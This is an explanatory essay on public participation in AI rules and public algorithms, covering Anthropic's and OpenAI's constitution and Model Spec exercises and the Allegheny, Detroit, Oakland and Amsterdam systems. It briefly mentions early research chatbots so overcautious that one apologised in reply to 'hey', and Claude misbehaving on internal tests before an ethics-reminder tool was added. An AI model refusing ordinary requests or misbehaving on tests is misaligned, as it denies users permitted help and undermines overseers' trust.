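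People could also use the subfloor to bargain with the company that owns the foundation model. A single writer has almost no leverage over a developer that trained a model on her articles, but a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents American media workers, could help newsrooms and writers press their copyright claims together and negotiate a licence. Of the possibilities in the paper, this comes closest to giving people independent power over the model itself, because it relies on copyright law and a union.

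The case studies are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues based them on real organisations and talked to an expert in each field. The plan also works better for tools that institutions install than for chatbots that people use directly. A clinic can refuse transcription software for its patients, but a person can ask a chatbot about a rash without going through an institution. The answer depends largely on the default behaviour the company sets, so the foundation still matters even if most participation moves elsewhere.

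### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. Staff write a list of principles, known as a constitution. A grader model compares pairs of possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses of that kind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as easier for the public to understand and debate than training on the choices of paid raters, because anyone can read the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tested whether members of the public could supply the principles.

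A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants had been confused and had submitted off-topic statements. In the research paper on the project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter also removed people who had heard of ChatGPT and had no particular reason to talk about it, though AI may affect them too.

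Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed submissions it considered duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275.

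Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each. The organisers had no principled basis for this cut-off and chose it to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one, which they thought would make training more likely to work. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

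About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The scoring rule excluded both sides of some disagreements, such as a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Suresh and colleagues object that developers kept what people agreed on and removed what was controversial. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public's model as promising but notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

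That second criticism is only partly right. Either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported, which a simple majority vote would not allow. But the rule doesn't protect a small minority spread across both groups. If 5 per cent of each group objected and everybody else agreed, the statement would still score 0.90. When the public is evenly split, the constitution doesn't cover the subject, which leaves the matter to the model and the people who train it.

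### What the public's version changed

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the difference was especially large for disability.

Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. This is a small lead, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it only just significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference.

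The models also behaved differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the other refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined more often to give an opinion on survey questions about politics. Both behaviors are consistent with the public's emphasis on objectivity.

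These examples suggest that the constitution had an effect, but the team had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. Anthropic called this choice "likely a mistake".

Technical settings also mattered. Early versions of both models were so overcautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. Staff fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. Participants did not vote on that weight, though anyone using the model would have noticed its effects sooner than those of most of the principles.

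Neither research model was a product, and at the time Claude still relied on a constitution curated by Anthropic employees. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI compares people's views with its rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts, on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, and explained their choices.

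OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what a chatbot may say, particularly about politics, about sexual or graphic material, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers, so the 80 per cent figure could be different for subjects that participants would have chosen. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Model Spec required.

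Where people's judgments differed most from the ranking model's output, a researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to the text. Internal reviewers then decided which to adopt, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credited the survey with several improvements in its September 2025 update.

One adopted change concerns political writing. The new wording in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, provided that it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. The old text already allowed general persuasive content, so the change mostly makes an existing permission clearer.

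OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, reports that many participants favoured political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI refused because of the risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but deferred it until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions, and the October 2025 Model Spec still barred tailored persuasion and restricted erotica.

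OpenAI had good reasons to set aside some of the participants' answers. A person who compares four responses to one prompt can see what a tailored argument does for one reader, but not what millions of such arguments might do to an election. OpenAI notes that participants judged each case in isolation, for instance without weighing erotica against children's safety. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and then counted the missing context among its reasons.

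### Asking people after they have talked

Deliberation is meant to give people that context before they answer. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same survey before and after reading briefing materials, discussing the issues in small online groups and questioning experts.

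After the discussions, majorities accepted chatbots that seem human and chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users know about it. Deliberative processes are good at producing conditional results like this, whereas someone voting on the statement "AI should remember what I say" has to accept or reject it whole.

The forum gave people more time and information than OpenAI's survey did, and it covered trade-offs that the Polis exercise had left to the model. But it gave participants no more authority, because others set the agenda and Meta could decide what to do with their answers. If a company wants to know what people would think once they understood the risks of tailored political messages, the forum is a better method than the survey, though the results would still only be advice.

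### Staff and invited experts in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Staff wrote it after seeking feedback from people in different fields and traditions, without a public vote like the one in 2023. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the talks Anthropic has held since then with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company plans to talk next to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. It hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for.

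The talks have already led to one experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool built into its decision-making, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

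A thousand people voting on short statements would probably not have come up with that idea, which is a reason to consult specialists. But specialists invited by the company are less representative than the 2023 sample, and they advise without voting. Anthropic says it also wants to learn how AI affects work and the distribution of power. Workers and communities may have more to say about those subjects than about how an AI's character should form.

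OpenAI has also kept approval inside the company. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across its departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, but its notes on the Model Spec updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 do not attribute any change to that process. The notes are summaries, so they could omit smaller contributions.

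In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published survey data that outsiders can use. The dataset contains about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Some criteria were drafted in advance, and participants wrote the others. The full version keeps the disagreements, while the core version has up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

The full and core versions can differ greatly. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two of the full version's criteria were to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to include relevant Islamic context. The core version has neither. As in the Polis exercise, the shorter text is easier to apply because it leaves out what people disagree about. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

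They tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, of whom 297 had not taken part before. The criteria predicted which answer an individual preferred a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Public criteria can therefore describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but still be a poor guide to what any one person in it wants.

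OpenAI stresses that the criteria represent the participants' views and not its own, so publishing them does not commit the company to following them. Critics can still use them to measure how far a new model departs from what the participants asked for.

### Who had the last word

The table compares who controlled each exercise. "None announced" means that the organisers did not describe any way for participants to challenge a decision.

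| Exercise | Who set the question | Who chose the participants | Who decided what to adopt | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis exercise, 2023 | Organisers, though participants could add statements | Organisers, through a survey company | Organisers for the research model, Anthropic for Claude | None announced |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta and Stanford | Meta | None announced |
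| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | None announced |
| Anthropic's talks, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Anthropic | None announced |

The companies have a reasonable defence. There was no established method for this in 2023, and the likely alternative was for staff to write the rules alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data and listed their mistakes and judgement calls, so outsiders can rerun the Polis selection with a different cut-off and see which principles change. Both companies also changed their rules in response, if only slightly. It is also not obvious that a thousand people should be able to bind a company whose products are used around the world. Huang and colleagues warn that principles from US adults are unlikely to reflect the views of other publics.

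Participants also agreed with one another more than the critics' emphasis on conflict might suggest. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each statement divided people, and the median result was equivalent to a split of about 88 to 12 if nobody passed. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and the same people might disagree about whether a respectful chatbot should contradict a user's religious beliefs.

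The critics' best point is that organisers control the agenda even where participants have real influence over the answers. Suresh and colleagues observe that participants in such exercises have little say over whether a company develops a model, what other data it trains on, what people may use it for, or whether the company releases it. For example, one participant in the Polis exercise proposed restricting access to AI for people with criminal records. Moderators removed the statement under criteria that excluded anything infeasible or about a product's capabilities. This made sense for an experiment on training, since the wording of a constitution cannot control who opens an account, but it meant that participants could debate how the chatbot should behave and not who should have access to it.

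The defence that these were first attempts also gets weaker with time. In February 2025, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future. The survey six months later was a step towards that, but OpenAI still made the final decision. It could have allowed an appeal without giving the public a veto, by sending the two proposals it had not adopted back to the same thousand people, explaining the risks it was worried about, and publishing their new answers.

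## What happens when people object to a system a government wants to use?

A parent cannot opt out of a child welfare hotline the way someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can stop using it. People who object to a government's AI system often want officials to drop it rather than adjust it. In Allegheny County, Detroit, Oakland and Amsterdam, officials changed a system or adopted new rules much more readily than they gave anything up. Amsterdam eventually dropped its system, 20 months after welfare recipients' representatives asked it to.

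### Allegheny County: scoring calls about children

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which calls to its child welfare hotline to investigate. The tool uses more than 100 factors about each child, from county data that include publicly funded mental health care and county jail bookings. It scores each child from 1 to 20, based mainly on the risk that a judge will place the child in care within two years. Staff see the highest score of any child in the household, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate.

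The Allegheny County Department of Human Services held six meetings about the project, according to its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). At the first three, it collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". It then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The department says this feedback influenced the project, but gives no example.

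Pandey and Saxena, who compare Allegheny with Detroit and Oakland, object that "community" here meant professionals, because the stakeholders named in an evaluation of the process were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. However, they quote the passage about the six meetings only as far as the first three, leaving out the open ones. The list also describes the people the evaluators interviewed, not those who came to the meetings.

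Even so, nothing in the department's account shows that parents took part. The department does mention families when it has met them. For a later predictive tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists sessions with families who had used prevention services, with a focus on fathers.

*Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, reports that outside stakeholders who attended the presentations generally called them "encouraging" and "informative". One topic was whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had. The department also set aside the question of consent because call screeners could already look at these records.

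Families had a more basic objection to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, according to a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, which Pandey and Saxena cite. The department answers part of this in its FAQ, where it reports that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45 per cent of families. Two of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, co-wrote Brown's study, so they knew about the objection. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that families and child welfare workers also saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

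The county did adopt safeguards. Those it can trace to anyone's advice came largely from two academics who reviewed the tool's ethics. Staff received three hours of training on what the score means and where it fails. Investigators cannot see the score, and supervisors can overrule it even when the program labels an investigation "mandatory". In 2018 the department rebuilt the model, citing problems such as unstable data sources. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the program as still in use.

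### What happened when caseworkers disagreed

Supervisors often used their discretion. In the tool's first full year, they investigated only 63 per cent of reports with a "mandatory" score. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared what the algorithm would have done alone with what staff did. As Pandey and Saxena report, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between black and white children in rates of investigation. Workers reduced it to 9 per cent by considering each family's wider situation and allowing for the model's limits. They did so by overriding erroneous decisions, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

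This is good evidence for letting staff disagree with a score, but it does not show that families would be better off without one. The county never let the algorithm decide alone, so Cheng's comparison is with a hypothetical system. Stanford researchers hired by the county compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The gap in the rate of opened cases between black and white children narrowed, partly because staff opened more cases for white children. The county had changed other screening rules at about the same time, so the tool may not have caused all of the narrowing. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

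These results are compatible because a tool can be more biased than its users and still help them do better than they would alone. Its effect also depends on how much attention they pay to it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, and they attributed the mismatch to the algorithm relying on history and lacking context. The study found no sign of principled resistance to the tool.

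Caseworkers' discretion gives families some protection but no power of their own. A parent who thinks the county should not score her family at all is not allowed to see the score, and can only hope that a supervisor disagrees with it.

### Detroit: a vote three years after the contract

Detroit's police added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses, under a 2017 contract with DataWorks Plus. According to Pandey and Saxena, the city signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. The police department adopted a written policy on facial recognition in 2019. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights organisations had opposed the technology at several council hearings.

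On 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. Before the vote, Tawana Petty, a community organiser, told members that the city had used facial recognition against black residents even though the technology was racially biased and mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate said crime victims wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice.

The opposition did win a law in 2021, when the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. Under this rule, the police could not have introduced facial recognition as they did in 2017. But the objectors had wanted to end a system already in use, and the ordinance gave them a say only over new ones.

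The ordinance also has an exception for "exigent circumstances". The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council handles approval in closed session. Petty called this a "predictable slippery slope", because the police could ask for one extension after another. Some exception is reasonable, since police responding to a kidnapping cannot wait for a public hearing. A narrower clause could have defined the emergencies in advance and required a public vote within weeks.

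By then Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat this as evidence of a separate harm, in which people who testify repeatedly without getting a real answer stop feeling able to act politically. This is plausible, but they did not interview anyone, and one organiser's words cannot show how common the harm is.

### Oakland: the police must ask first

Residents of Oakland, California, organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, and in January 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. A later ordinance, amended in 2021, requires city departments to get the city council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected.

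The commission does not have what Pandey and Saxena call a "binding no". The council can refuse the police, and it can also approve a purchase that the commission opposed. On Arnstein's ladder, the commission is still only consultative. The law changes the order of events, because the police must make their case, and elected members must vote on it, before the police buy anything. Pandey and Saxena contrast this with Allegheny, where the county decided how much consultation was enough.

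The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to gather information from city departments. In 2021 Secure Justice, a campaign group, went to court, contending that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by not providing documents the commission had requested. Without the documents, volunteers can comment only on what the police choose to show them, and a department with paid staff can outlast people who review its reports in their spare time. Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency clause, and its own organisers saw immediately that the city could use it to evade the rules.

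Still, the ordinance gave the objectors grounds to sue, which a broken promise to "engage the community" probably would not have done. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed a law of this kind by 2021.

### Amsterdam: asked to stop, and carried on

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were already making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit a person's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), whose reporters obtained the model and its test results. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

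The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it.

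In its letter, the council called the system "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. To find them, the city would have to run every applicant's personal data through a model. The council also objected to some of the variables, such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

The city acted on the objection to the variables by cutting the number of inputs, eventually to 15, and removing age. The city continued with the system, and the Participation Council took no further part.

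In May 2022 the first full test showed that the model treated foreigners worse. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch ones. The city had chosen this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By a different measure the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because 39.6 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. Whether the model was unfair to foreigners or to Dutch citizens therefore depended partly on officials' choice of values.

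The team then changed the training data to give less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had warranted investigation and more weight to those in which one had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap by nationality in tests. The pilot began in spring 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications.

| Who chose the applications | Groups more likely to face a needless investigation |
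|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at choosing them. The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, saying that the model "appeared to perform better", false positives fell and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse relied on totals that the city calculated for it, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records. Lighthouse also notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the two were not compared side by side.

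The objection that counted came from Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, who already had the authority to stop the project and did so in November 2023. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended stopping it that month. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

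Two months later the city council abolished the Participation Council because, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The notice does not connect the decision to Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the successor, a new Advisory Council, can also only advise, and the city executive appoints its members. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. The new council has administrative support, which Oakland's volunteers lacked, and the executive must explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time.

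### The legibility trap

Governments that hold many meetings still rarely hear "no", and Pandey and Saxena locate the problem in how officials record what people tell them. They borrow the idea of legibility from James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency can process a comment about data security or a count of people who attended, but it has no category for a demand that it not have the system at all. The agency can then report truthfully that it consulted the community, even though its record omits the demand that would have constrained it most. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap.

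They expect the trap wherever three conditions hold: an agency has to account for itself through records, it sets the categories for those records before it meets anyone, and the strongest objections do not fit those categories. A more skilful facilitator will not help in these cases, because the categories are already fixed.

To test the idea, they collected 22 documents: eight on Allegheny, seven on Detroit and seven on Oakland. These include contracts, evaluations, ordinances, meeting records and a few from outside government. Pandey developed a coding scheme using the first ten documents and applied it to the rest. Saxena coded all 22 independently, and the two resolved their differences through discussion. The scheme has five categories, which they illustrate with Allegheny's sentence calling community engagement a priority and counting six meetings.

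| Category | Question | Answer for Allegheny's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Who speaks, and do affected people appear as speakers or as data? | Only the county speaks |
| Input language | What words describe people's contribution? | "Priority", and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | How does the institution justify its decision? | It gives no reason here |
| Structural position | Where in the document do people's views appear? | Prominently, but without any content |
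| Absence markers | What did people say elsewhere that is missing here? | Whatever they said at the meetings |

### Do official records really lose the demand to stop?

The county's later writing fits the theory well. In its 2020 account of engagement on the newer tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that "all input was incorporated" into development. This could be true only if nobody asked the county not to develop the tool, or if the county did not count such a request as input.

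However, the Allegheny case is weaker evidence than Pandey and Saxena suggest. They say they included one community document for each case and looked for absences only where such evidence existed, but their list has no community document for Allegheny. The poverty objection comes from Brown's research interviews, and Pandey and Saxena do not show that anyone raised it at the six meetings. Their list also has no minutes of those meetings. Lipton, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, asked the county for minutes under Pennsylvania's public records law and received a large set of files, so they may exist.

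They also exaggerate in saying that the ethics review stayed entirely within a framework of predictive accuracy. Its two reviewers treated accuracy as the main consideration, and thought it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate tool. But the reviewers also discussed racial bias in the data, asked whether the services that follow a high score do any good, and warned the county not to use the tool as an excuse to cut staff.

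In Detroit, council members heard Petty's objection before they voted, and Petty's words survive in a report by the radio station WDET, which Pandey and Saxena treat as part of the official record. Tate's reported reason does not answer the charge of racial surveillance, but politicians have long ignored arguments in debates, and we don't need a theory of documentation to explain that. The objectors were outvoted, and a better record of what they said might not have changed any votes.

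Amsterdam, which is not in the study, is a counterexample to any claim that official records omit demands not to deploy a system. In its account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city states that the Participation Council wanted it to stop using the algorithm, and lists the council's reasons. However, the account covers the final decision of April 2024, and such a demand is easier to admit once the project has ended.

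The Algorithm Register, a public register that is supposed to inform citizens about government algorithms, looks more like what Pandey and Saxena would predict. Its *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff. The entry omits the Participation Council's demand and the bias that appeared in the pilot.

The Amsterdam case also resembles the trap in how officials responded to the letter. They read all of it and acted on the part that a data scientist could carry out, which was to delete a variable. The demand to stop was harder to act on, because the Participation Council could only advise and the team's job was to build the model. In its account, the city credits participation with a "crucial role" in development, which is an odd description because the letter advised against developing the model.

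Pandey and Saxena say a co-design process would prove them wrong if it gave a community real accountability over a working public system without outside legal authority. Amsterdam's process doesn't meet this test, since the city consulted the council without sharing control and never put the system into regular use. But this test only addresses whether people need legal authority. Researchers could directly test whether records filter what people say by comparing recordings of public meetings with the official summaries and counting the demands left out.

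Documents alone cannot show why an objection is missing. Officials may have filtered it out, nobody may have made it, or it may have reached the director by telephone. Some of the coding also depends heavily on interpretation, and the two authors report no measure of how often they agreed. For instance, they treat views in an appendix as peripheral. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), on a programme that uses a predictive model to make referrals, has its summary of stakeholder meetings in an appendix. Even there, a summary that reports what people said would be more useful to a critic than a prominent sentence that only counts meetings.

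The narrower claim is easier to defend. Agencies tend to report engagement in terms of meetings and adjustments, and such a report can look complete without showing whether anyone asked them to stop. An agency could fix this omission by publishing each demand not to deploy a system, along with its response. Publishing the demands would not make the agency agree to them, so the vote in Detroit and the ordinance in Oakland matter more than a published record.

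### The officials' case

Officials can understand an objection and still have good reasons to go ahead. Tate was speaking for crime victims, who may live in the same neighbourhoods as the people under surveillance. Pandey and Saxena give no figures for how many crimes facial recognition solved or how many people it misidentified in Detroit, so their account doesn't show whether the council struck the right balance.

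Allegheny's case is stronger because it has numbers. Before the tool was introduced, staff had decided not to investigate one in four of the children whom the model would have put in the highest risk group. Nine in ten of those children were reported again within two years. Staff had investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk reports, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to a child's removal. The other families had been investigated for nothing, and neglected young children cannot speak for themselves at community meetings.

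Some of these figures may repeat the bias that families complain of, because a new report depends on who is watching a family. The county also checked the scores against hospital records. Of the children with the highest score, 0.65 per cent were treated in hospital for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest, so it is hard to argue that the score measures only poverty and suspicion.

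Officials also ask critics to compare a tool with what it replaces. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) points out that it had no assessment tool before this one, and that the checklists other places use are subjective and prone to error. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

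The objectors also criticised the caseworkers' existing process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council told reporters that its members had always said it was discriminatory. They wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden of paperwork instead. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, wondered whether the money for the project, which the city put at roughly €535,000, could have paid for more personal contact with residents. An official who offers only a choice between the algorithm and the existing process excludes such options.

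Objections also raise the question of who should make the final decision. The Participation Council had 15 members, and about 35,000 people in Amsterdam receive welfare. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. If a small appointed body could veto any policy it disliked, voters would lose some power, and taxpayers and future applicants would have no say in its decisions.

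That is a good argument for letting elected representatives decide, but in two of these cities they got the chance very late. Detroit's council had not approved the original contract and voted only when it came up for renewal. Amsterdam's councillors learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start and a year after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked. If officials had taken the disagreement to the councillors in 2022, they could have weighed the welfare recipients' objection against the promised savings before the city had a finished model to defend.

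## Where do workers and communities get power of their own?

When Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to drop its welfare algorithm, the council had nothing to withhold if the city refused. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that most participation in AI similarly lacks "teeth", because developers choose whom to include, can exclude them at any time, and decide which suggestions count.

Maas and Moreno Inglés draw on the philosophical idea of domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked will. People may live well under a benevolent dictator, but they have no guarantee that the dictator will treat them well next year. Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that comparing AI developers to dictators may seem extreme, but participants cannot make a developer use their feedback, and people left out cannot make anyone invite them. On this view, a company that listens carefully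 still dominates people if it could stop listening tomorrow without consequences.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI calls for so much participation. Participation is slow and expensive, and Himmelreich thinks it needs a justification such as coercion, but that AI rarely makes an institution coercive if it wasn't already. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. This stretches the idea of coercion, since people can't opt out of these institutions' use of spreadsheets either. The reply is more convincing for particular systems that people cannot avoid, such as Amsterdam's welfare algorithm.

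Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest a law that would add an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to the design process. This checker would advise on whom to invite and make sure developers took participants' views into account. Developers would have to disclose what they heard and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés do not settle who would appoint the checker or whether it could stop a launch. They also recommend exploring new forms of ownership, such as cooperatives and data trusts, but concede that nobody has a clear plan for creating them.

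Some workers and communities already have independent power because a company needs something they can refuse to provide, such as their work, a building site or their data.

### Bargaining over AI at work

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace except senior executives. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers much ordinary software that logs who did what. If an employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

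This right is strong, but it is not a veto. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision, which may be to approve the system. In practice, the council can insist on conditions, such as that managers will not use the software's logs to discipline anyone.

A 2021 amendment requires employers to tell the council in good time about any plans to use AI and to discuss the effects on employees. When the council has to assess an AI system, it can call in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one. Few of the outsiders in Delgado's 80 projects had similar rights.

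The council's power depends on whether the employer can use a system to monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A council also cannot normally forbid an employer to automate jobs. In larger workplaces it can obtain compensation for people who lose out from a major change, but the employer still decides whether to make the change. Many small firms have no council, and customers and patients have no vote in one.

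American screenwriters won terms on AI by striking. In 2023 their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), reached a three-year agreement with the studios that ended a 148-day strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

The Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 contract allows AI but limits what a studio can gain from it. WGA East's guide *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI does not count as a writer. If a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires someone to fix it, the contract treats that person as the screenplay's first writer, so the studio cannot pay only the fee for a rewrite. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give to a writer, and they cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.

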